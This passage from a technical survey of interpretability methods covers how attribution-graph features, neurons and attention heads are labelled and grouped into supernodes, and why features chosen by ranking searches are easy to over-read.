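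The Dallas graph has a milder case. One node in its "capital cities / say a capital city" group has the same layer (21) and index (5943) as the feature that Neuronpedia's newer labelling method calls "cities", so it is very probably the same feature. "Cities" fits the feature's Neuronpedia page, and "say a capital city" reasonably describes its role in this graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the opposite mistake, inferring a feature's role from its page. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They first took it for a feature of sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in its example texts. They discovered the error by running the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where the feature fired. Few topics allow such a complete check, and they suspect that their labels for less well-defined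 topics, such as refusals, contain more errors of this kind.

### The greater-than study

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares features' database pages with their roles in a circuit, using a task that researchers already understood fairly well. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and GPT-2 Small has to continue it with a two-digit year later than 11. Earlier work had traced this ability to MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

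Goodfire built an attribution graph for this prompt and took the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer. The table compares these effects with the features' top activating texts.

| Feature | Top activating texts | Effect on the answer |
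|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Later years in passages full of dates | Promotes years above about 60, largely regardless of the starting year |
| 349410 | Tokens before numbers under 30 in many contexts | Active only for the starting year 11, and promotes years close to it |
| 402486 | Tokens before numbers under 31 | Promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones |
| 399423 | "And" in "pros and cons", "or" in "right or wrong" | Promotes even years and suppresses odd ones after an odd starting year |

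Judging by its page, feature 425104 seems to detect later dates, but it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Goodfire says the reason for such mismatches is unclear and suggests that features may behave differently in isolation than in combination.

Part of the reason lies in the calculation itself. A feature's direct effect on the answer z, after the starting year y, is:

effect(y, z) = a(y) × c(z)

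Here a(y) is the feature's strength, which is never negative, and c(z) is fixed by the feature's decoder directions and the unembedding matrix. Changing the starting year can strengthen or weaken the whole pattern, but it can't move the boundary between the years the feature promotes and those it suppresses. One feature therefore can't directly compute "greater than y" for every y. The comparison has to come from several features that are active for different starting years, or from effects that pass through later layers.

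Feature 399423, the parity feature, is the hardest to explain. It ranked sixth of 146 features for its contribution to the answer "20", although whether a year is even has nothing to do with whether it is later than 1711. Goodfire proposes that the feature represents opposition in general, so that an even number follows an odd one as "cons" follows "pros". In their review, Lindsey and colleagues more cautiously call the feature a heuristic that seems inappropriate for the task.

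The formula makes it doubtful that the feature represents opposition, at least through its direct effect. A general feature for opposites should promote odd numbers after an even year, but c(z) is the same in every context, so this feature can directly promote only even numbers. At a given strength, it promotes them just as much when it fires in "pros and cons", but this makes little difference there because no number is a likely next word. The feature may respond to two unrelated things, or it may represent opposition through later layers that the calculation ignores.

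The feature may appear in the graph because it helps the model choose among the valid years. The graph traces what raised or lowered particular answers, and being even favors 20 over 19 and 21, though all three are later than 11. A feature can therefore have a large edge to "20" without taking part in the comparison. The feature's page can't show whether that happened here. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might remove such distractors.

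### Looking up neurons

Arora and colleagues, who use neurons as nodes instead of dictionary features, traced the Dallas question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They looked the neurons up in an existing set of automated labels. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate labels, and a second model had picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron's identifier gives its layer, its index and a sign. The sign is included because a neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can mean different things.

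Neuron circuits have no error nodes, since the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly, but their size is a harder problem. The method found 257 important neurons for the question, and the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with a transcoder. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the neurons by their labels and left the other 234 out of the diagram.

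Altering the groups of neurons gave more independent support. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

Neuron labels describe the text where a neuron fires rather than what the neuron does. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un", so a search for "Austin" would have missed it. The most important "say a capital" neuron has a label about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals, but steering this neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

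Marks and colleagues reported that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of features, with about 1,500 neurons needed to explain half of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. By "neurons" they meant entries in the output vectors of the model's components. Arora and colleagues instead used the entries inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear step, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 of these neurons reproduced nearly all of their model's performance. The counts from the two studies are not directly comparable because the models differed greatly in size. Still, anyone looking up a "neuron" needs to know which vector it belongs to.

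### Looking up attention heads

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head has one set of weights that determines which earlier tokens it reads and another that determines what it copies from them. The block's output is the sum of what its heads copy. Many earlier circuit studies used heads as nodes, so a researcher may well have a list of heads and want to know what they mean.

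In the two feature-based methods, an attention head is not a node, so it has no database page. Marks and colleagues train a dictionary on the output of the whole attention block. In an attribution graph, heads contribute only to the edges. To describe one head with features, a researcher has to use a dictionary trained on something larger, such as the block's output or the residual stream.

Feeding the head's output directly into the borrowed encoder is an unreliable way to find its active features, because the encoder applies a threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3, and two heads each contribute 2 to its input. On the full activation, the input is 4 and the feature fires. If the researcher encodes each head separately, the feature stays inactive both times, and neither head appears to contribute to it. Conversely, a head that contributes 5 appears to activate the feature, even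 if another head contributes −4 and the feature never fires in the model.

The encoder's constants add to the problem, because they were fitted to full activations and encoding each head's output separately applies them once per head. A single head's output may also be unlike anything in the dictionary's training data, in which case the reconstruction error could be large.

A safer way is to encode the full activation, as in training, and then split the input of each active feature among the heads:

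share of head h = e · o(h)

Here e is the feature's encoder row and o(h) is the head's output. If the dictionary covers the block's output, the shares of all the heads plus the constants equal the feature's input exactly. If it covers the residual stream, the sum also includes everything that earlier layers wrote, and the normalisation steps need care. The shares show which features the head helped to activate on this prompt, but they omit any part of the head's output that ended up in the reconstruction error.

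Neither approach explains why the head read from one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues show that this gap can be serious. In one prompt, which mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", some heads find the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The method freezes attention, so the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the predicted "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues mention a later extension that accounts for attention, but it was not yet available for open models when they wrote.

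### Addition as a lookup table

Even accurate labels can mislead readers about how a model represents something. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models place numbers on a helix. One part of the representation grows with the number, while other parts trace circles. On one circle, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a position. A model could add two numbers by rotating along these circles.

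In Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits through a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths give 95. Ameisen and colleagues call features like the one for last digits lookup-table features, because each covers a particular combination of inputs.

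Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the transcoder's training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry. The transcoder can split a circle into separate features, each with a clear page, but none of those pages would show that the features belong to a circle or which ones are neighbours.

However, the lookup tables are not purely an artefact of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument that some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so:

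input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems then have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive, and the feature fires for that problem too. A feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and neither can a neuron with this kind of threshold. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly compatible with the circular account, but concede that the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

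Experiments that change the features support the paths in the graph but not every detail. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph records one computation, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues point out that researchers usually discover general structure, such as the helix, by studying many related prompts together. Marks and colleagues average over a dataset, which comes closer to describing a whole task. However, this requires prompts that isolate the behaviour, and an average can hide a feature that matters on only a few of them.

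The type of transcoder also affects which steps a graph shows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built with one transcoder per layer contains a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder shows a few early features in place of this chain. If the model really does go back and forth between the city and the country, the cross-layer graph omits those steps.

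The graph also normally omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can explain the model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To understand why the model made up an answer about an unfamiliar person, we need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking up the features that were active in only one of the two.

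## Grouping a circuit's features under one name

An attribution graph often contains several nodes for the same concept, such as the six "Texas" features in the Dallas graph. Researchers combine such nodes into a supernode, a set of features or neurons that seem to represent the same concept or have the same function on the prompt. A diagram with groups named "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" is much easier to follow than one with dozens of separate nodes. Researchers can also suppress or amplify a whole supernode at once, which is useful because suppressing only one feature may leave others for the same concept to compensate.

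Making supernodes by hand takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Human annotators also leave most of a graph unnamed. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, worked with a graph of the Dallas prompt that had 1,182 features, while the public human-made version has names for only about 20.

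### Deciding what belongs together

Grouping requires decisions that the feature pages don't settle. Patel and colleagues had to write these decisions down as instructions for a language model, which makes them easy to inspect:

- "Texas" and "say Texas" are separate groups, and features that suppress "Texas" get their own group too.
- The right level of detail depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, several other Southern states might share a group while Texas keeps its own.
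- Features for another sense of a word, such as "capital" in finance, go into a separate group.
- Features for punctuation, prepositions and sentence structure stay ungrouped unless the prompt is about grammar. The model should also drop any group with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. It should usually keep neighbouring states, since these may be competing answers.

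The last instruction makes a graph tidier but may remove evidence of something unexpected. Goodfire's parity feature, which fires on "pros and cons" but helps GPT-2 predict an even year, would probably stay ungrouped under these rules. The "synergy" feature that human annotators kept in their "Michael Jordan" group could also be left ungrouped.

### Three ways to automate the grouping

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. They take a pruned graph of transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B and give GPT-5 mini four tasks:

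1. Describe each feature, using five activating texts and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and sort them into named groups.
3. Assign the other features in batches of 50, adding a new group only rarely.
4. Merge equivalent groups, move misplaced features and drop irrelevant groups.

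This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. The method ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges, so it can group two features with similar descriptions even if they affect different parts of the graph.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the neurons in their circuits by what they do on a set of related prompts. For each neuron they compute an attribution profile, which consists of two lists. One estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely answer:

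input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to answer j = m · ∂zⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the token's embedding and zⱼ is the answer's logit. To compare two neurons, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two results, s₁ and s₂, with a harmonic mean:

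similarity = 2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

This mean is low if either value is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the answers in opposite directions, the result is zero.

The program averages these similarities over the prompts where both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, a standard way to split a network into closely connected parts. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand. Language models then write and score a description of each cluster.

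Arora and colleagues grouped neurons into 64 clusters using questions about state capitals. Essentially no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. However, the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within and between clusters on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19.

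Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on new prompts. A language model picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program measures where each feature fires in these sentences and assigns it a role by fixed rules, which the table simplifies:

| Where the feature fires | Role | Example of a name |
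|---|---|---|
| Most strongly on the same content word each time | Detects a word | Texas |
| Most strongly on words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Promotes a nearby content word | Say (Austin) |
| On much of the sentence, with no clear peak | Represents a relationship | (capital) related |
| Most strongly on several related content words | Represents a concept | Hopper |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One layer-20 feature shows why the extra prompts help. In the Dallas prompt it fires only on "is", so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. In the new sentences it also fires on "as" and "the", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", and its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". It also fires on the "is" before "Austin", so it may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

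A researcher can trace every assignment back to a rule, but Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French words to the list.

### Automated groups and human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had released with circuit-tracer. The prompts covered analogies, grammar, simple sums and facts in three languages. A language model wrote one description of each group from the descriptions of its features, and a judge model used that description in two tests. In feature detection, the judge had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.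 The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Automated, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
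| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

Human and automated groups did about equally well on text detection, including with two other judge models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, both scores were lower, at 72.0% for the human groups and 70.9% for the full automated ones.

The large difference on feature detection is less meaningful. The pipeline sorts features by their descriptions, and this test measures whether a language model can match features to groups by their descriptions. The wrong options may also be harder to rule out for the human groups. People named only about 34 features per graph, so an ungrouped feature could easily fit one of their groups, whereas most of the features left ungrouped by the full pipeline are ones it classified as irrelevant.

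The random groups contained features from the same graphs, and the same language model described them. Their low scores show that a set of features from a graph does not score well just because a model has summarized it. But random grouping is an easy baseline to beat. A group of features that all fire on the digit 4 would also beat it, whether or not the group helped explain how the model adds.

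The tests also don't measure overlap, so people and the pipeline could get similar scores while choosing different features. On a prompt about the season after spring, the pipeline formed a "say summer" group where the human annotators had a broader one for seasons and times of year. Both relied on similar evidence, the activating texts and promoted tokens on the feature pages, so a misleading page can lead a person and a language model to the same mistake. The result is good evidence that a language model can sort feature pages about as coherently as people do, but it does not independently confirm that either reading is right.

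Arora and colleagues compared an expert's and a language model's descriptions of eight groups of neurons, which researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas question. The expert and the model worked from the same data, and a second model used their descriptions to predict the attribution profiles. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model. For effects on the output, it was 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the model. However, the model's result was the best of 20 attempts per group.

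### Recovering the intermediate step

Prompts about capitals are a better test, because researchers know which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half about US states and half about other countries. Their pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in the graphs for 97 of them. Of the other three graphs, two contained the relevant features but the pipeline had not grouped them, and the third contained no such features after pruning.

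GPT-5 mini had the prompt and the likely answers as input, so it could have inferred from them that a "Texas" group belonged between Dallas and Austin. Its instructions are to take group names only from the feature descriptions, but a language model may not always follow its instructions, so changing the groups in Gemma was an important check. Setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had initially got wrong.

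The increase is the stronger evidence, because suppressing almost any large set of features can damage an answer. In Birardi and Paulo's tests on state capitals, suppressing the named groups removed the original answer in 93% of cases, but suppressing random sets of features removed it in 83%. In their three other domains, suppressing random sets removed the original answer more often than suppressing the named groups did.

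Arora and colleagues also switched off their neuron clusters one at a time on the Dallas question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the cluster "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect when switched off, which makes these two results more convincing.

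However, the label "Dallas Texas" combines a city and a state that the human annotators kept separate. This may be because a neuron for the city and a neuron for the state can both depend on the token "Dallas" and both favour "Austin", so their attribution profiles can be nearly identical even if one comes before the other. The clustering can then merge the two steps that make the question interesting.

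The choice of nodes also affects the grouping. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on Gemma's neurons, it grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, the neuron version had no "Vermont" group.

### Redirecting the answer

Birardi and Paulo used a more demanding test they call an entity swap. To change an answer from Sacramento to Austin, for example, they suppress the groups for California and amplify the groups from the Texas graph. The swap succeeds if the model then names Austin. A successful swap requires features that carry information about the new answer, while suppression alone only requires disrupting the old one.

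The researchers first compared their groups with the human-made ones from the Dallas graph, using each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The automated groups redirected the answer to Austin for 40 states and the human groups for 38. When the researchers shuffled the group names among the human-chosen features, the swap never worked. Amplifying the graph's 100 most influential features without grouping them worked for only six states.

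Interventions using the human groups amplified four features on average, compared with about 97 for the automated groups. Many of the features the automated method adds may therefore be unnecessary for changing the answer. The features to suppress came from the automated method in every condition, so the comparison covers only the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

The researchers then ran swaps in four domains and compared the named groups with two controls. The random sets had as many features in each layer as the named groups, but excluded features from the groups for the relevant concepts. The influential sets contained the highest-ranked nodes, up to the same total influence. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeeded.

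| Domain | Named groups, best setting for each pair | Named groups, one choice for the whole domain | Random sets | Influential sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 41.7 | 34.1 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First names of painters | 18.9 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The first column of results favours the named groups because it takes the best of seven combinations for each pair, while the random control had three attempts and the influential sets had one. The strength could be adjusted in every condition. The second column is a fairer comparison because it uses one combination and one strength throughout a domain. The named groups still do far better than the controls in the first three domains. For painters they have no clear advantage, and the influential sets covered only 56 of the 90 pairs.

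The researchers could not tell from accurate names which groups to change. For books, amplifying the groups for the title and author worked in 66.7% of cases, but also amplifying the groups for the character reduced the success rate to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that features for what the model reads interfere with those for what it should write.

The groupings were also less stable for books than for US states. Among features that appeared in the graphs of two different states, 7.3% fell into unrelated groups in the two graphs. For books the figure was 39.7%, which the researchers attribute partly to trouble matching literary names.

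### Coherent groups that miss the computation

These successes all involve chains of facts in which each step has an obvious name. Patel and colleagues also tried their pipeline on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. The resulting groups had names such as "plus sign", "digit 4" and "year digits", and did not show the separate paths for last digits and approximate size that researchers had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

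A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups by type. It classified 65% as features of the text, such as particular digits, and 29% as promoting a number. Only 12 names (about 1%) described a step in the arithmetic. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

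The feature pages may be part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues needed a plot of 10,000 additions to understand one such feature, and five example texts are a poor substitute. Gemma 2 2B may also add differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the missing groups may not all be failures of the pipeline.

A cluster can also affect behaviour strongly and still have a misleading name. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, together with about 150 variants of it. Switching off a cluster named "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers to the original prompt from 28% to 88%. Switching off another, "urgent medication reminders", reduced the share to zero. But the researchers think this cluster supports instruction-following in general. All the prompts in the dataset concerned medication, so a description based on them could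 easily mention medication, whatever the cluster does on other prompts.

### Annotating a thousand graphs

Automated grouping makes it practical to look for interesting computations without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages where Gemma's top prediction was correct but had a probability of at most 80%. Their pipeline annotated the graphs, and GPT-5.4 then rated each one for qualities such as hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for review and judged two of them interesting.

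One graph came from a sentence about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continued with "Animated". The graph had separate groups of features for several award categories, including documentaries, which suggests that the model was promoting several possible continuations at once.

The other sentence was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the next word was "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers and streams, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When Gemma continued writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may simply have helped the model predict "Fork". Two striking graphs out of 1,000 could also be partly due to chance. Suppressing the river groups would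 not settle the question, since "Fork" would become less likely under either explanation. A better test would keep "Fork" in the text and check whether changing the earlier river features alters what the model writes after it.

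## Why features chosen by a search are easy to over-read

The "North Fork" graph came from a search through 1,000 graphs, and most features that people look up are found in a similar way. Someone ranks many candidates and opens the pages of the few at the top. The reader can draw the wrong conclusion even if every page is accurate, because the ranking determines which pages the reader sees.

### What a search ranks

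| Search | What it ranks | How an irrelevant feature can rank high |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | Active features, by estimated effect on the answer | The effect depends on a peculiarity of this prompt |
| Largest activation difference | All features in a dictionary, by how differently they fire on two sets of prompts or in two models | The two sets also differ in wording, length or format |
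| Best match to a query | Labels, by closeness in meaning to the query | The label is wrong or covers only some of the feature's examples |
| Most striking graph | Whole graphs, by how interesting they look | One graph in a large collection looks meaningful by coincidence |

Researchers often use several selection steps in a row. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs for "prompts of interest", so they choose a prompt before the program ranks any features. They then decide which of the remaining nodes to show. A reader of the finished diagram can't tell how many alternatives were left out.

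A search that ranks features by a poorly chosen measure can fill the top of its list with useless ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a ranking of features in small Pythia models by how often they fired. Every feature at the top of that list had "the" as its top token.

### From a high rank to a meaning

The case for distrusting search-selected features runs as follows:

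1. The search ranked many candidates, and the reader sees only the top few.
2. Some candidates rank high by chance, or because of a property of the prompts that has nothing to do with the behaviour.
3. A reader who already knows the task decides what the top features mean after seeing the ranking.
4. Therefore a label that fits the task is weak evidence that the feature does what the label suggests.

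Only active features can have an attribution, so a search has fewer candidates than the size of the dictionary suggests, but the number is still large. If about 71 features are active per token in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, a prompt of ten tokens has more than 18,000 active nodes. Nobody can read 18,000 pages, so readers have to search, and that gives them a reason to check what the search returns.

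### How many features would pass by chance

Suppose a researcher has ten prompts, five about state capitals and five about other things, and looks for features that fire on all of the first five and none of the others. Consider a feature that has nothing to do with capitals and fires on each prompt with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. Its chance of separating the prompts perfectly is:

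(½)⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1/1,024

In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, we should expect 16 to separate the ten prompts perfectly. If the researcher searches 26 layers, with one dictionary for each, we should expect 416.

Testing on ten fresh prompts removes almost all of the 16 features that passed by chance. Each again has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so the expected number that pass both rounds is 16/1,024, or about 0.016. A feature that really tracks state capitals should pass both. The fresh prompts must play no part in the search, and they stop being fresh if the researcher adjusts the ranking after seeing the results on them.

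A Bonferroni correction reaches the same goal by requiring stronger evidence from the start. It divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. A perfect result on ten prompts has a probability of about 0.001, so it fails, and the researcher would need a perfect result on at least 19. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) applies this correction to video models and divides by the size of the whole dictionary, although most of its features never fire on the test videos. This makes the test stricter than necessary but prevents the researcher from choosing a convenient number of candidates afterwards.

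Real features differ from this model in ways that greatly change the answer. Most fire rarely. In a dictionary with 71 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature fires on 0.43% of tokens, which gives it about a 4% chance of firing somewhere in a ten-token prompt. If every feature were like this, the expected number of perfect separators in the dictionary would be only 0.002. But features vary widely in how often they fire, and the frequent ones contribute most of the expected number. If just 1% of the dictionary fired on half of all prompts, the expected number would be 0.16.

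The prompts aren't independent of each other either. If all five prompts about capitals use the same sentence with a different city, a feature will tend to fire on all of them or none. In the extreme case, the ten prompts act like only two independent ones. A feature that fires half the time then has a 1 in 4 chance of separating the sets perfectly, so we would expect 4,096 features to do so. Testing on new prompts written to the same template would not rule out any of these features.

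Features also share topics, so false results come in clusters. If a prompt set happens to mention sport, the search may return a dozen sports features at once, and a dozen related labels look more convincing than one.

Shuffling the prompts between the two sets accounts for the dependence between features without a formula. There are 252 ways to divide ten prompts into two sets of five. The researcher can repeat the whole search for each division and record the highest score. If the real division gives a higher top score than the other 251, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two sets may still differ in something other than the behaviour, and shuffling can't detect that.

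### Prompt sets that differ in more than the behaviour

Reasoning is a good example, because text that contains reasoning also contains phrases such as "let us consider". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared worked-out solutions with ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest strength in every passage and ranked the features by a standardised difference, Cohen's d:

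d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the top 100 features from each. Then they inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, including some with only small effects. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66 of the 100 features. They also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest result, which is itself a search and makes positive results more likely.

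For each of 248 of the features that had passed this test, a language model guessed what the feature responded to, then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The model had up to ten rounds per feature and found counterexamples for all 248. Many of the features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

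This is strong evidence against labeling these features "reasoning", but it doesn't show that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that such a representation could be spread over many features. Their test is also hard to pass, and it would help to know how often features with an uncontroversial meaning fail it.

They offer a reason why a search would find phrases instead of reasoning. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a direction for the word "wait", while the content of the reasoning is spread over 100 other directions with a component of 0.3 along each. Both parts have length 3, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If the directions are at right angles and the dictionary uses the L1 penalty with λ = 1, the best strength for each feature is its component minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The "wait" feature keeps a strength of 2.5 and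 the other 100 drop to zero, so a search can find only "wait". This simplifies how SAEs work, but it agrees with the experiments.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) separates wording from meaning using two kinds of held-out passage: some contain a reasoning relation, such as backtracking from a failed attempt, without the words that usually signal it, and others contain the words without the relation. The best-ranked features for backtracking in two ordinary token-level dictionaries detected it in under 5% of the passages without the usual words, compared with 66% for a dictionary trained on longer stretches of text. A researcher who had tested the token-level features only on more text of the original kind could easily have missed this failure.

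### An attribution is computed, not sampled

The chance calculation does not apply directly to an attribution graph. For a fixed prompt, model and dictionary, anyone who repeats the attribution calculation gets the same number, so a feature cannot get a large value through luck in sampling. On this view, ranking 18,000 nodes by attribution gives no reason to distrust the highest values.

This objection is right about the number, and there is experimental support for preferring attributions to correlations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain the difference with a small example. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it has no effect. Running more ordinary prompts would not reveal this, because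 the two entries are equal on every prompt, but computing the gradient of the output with respect to each entry would.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks, including country capitals and simple arithmetic. When they ablated single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of the cases with any effect. A linear regression on the features' activations was right in only 17 to 35%. Many of the failures involved features that never fired on the last token, the only token the regression used.

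Guo and colleagues then selected up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and ablated them on others. The sets with the highest attributions had larger average effects than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients, for every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets selected by a more elaborate statistical method in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their overall results but before running it.

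A large attribution is therefore often a sign that a feature will also matter on other prompts for the same task. However, the attributions behind this finding were averaged over many prompts, whereas an attribution graph usually covers one. A program can correctly calculate a feature's effect on a single prompt even when that effect depends on something peculiar to the prompt. Goodfire's parity feature did favour "20" in the greater-than task, but that is weak grounds for assuming it does the same for other years or for calling it a "greater than" feature.

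### Important features that do not recur

Another problem with the objection is that the list of candidates depends partly on chance, even if every attribution is exact, because training a dictionary starts from random numbers.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on each of ten models, changing only the random seed. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Two features from different runs counted as a match if their directions were similar (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

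Researchers already knew that many SAE features differ between runs, so 47 unmatched features might have seemed normal on their own. The comparison with the 50 random features shows that ranking by importance made the problem worse.

The cause is a small number of extremely large values in the activations, which put most of the variation along a single direction. A dictionary can represent this direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0), and the first entry is the dominant direction:

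| Dictionary | Features used | Strength of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 10 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 8.33 |
| C | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 8.33 |

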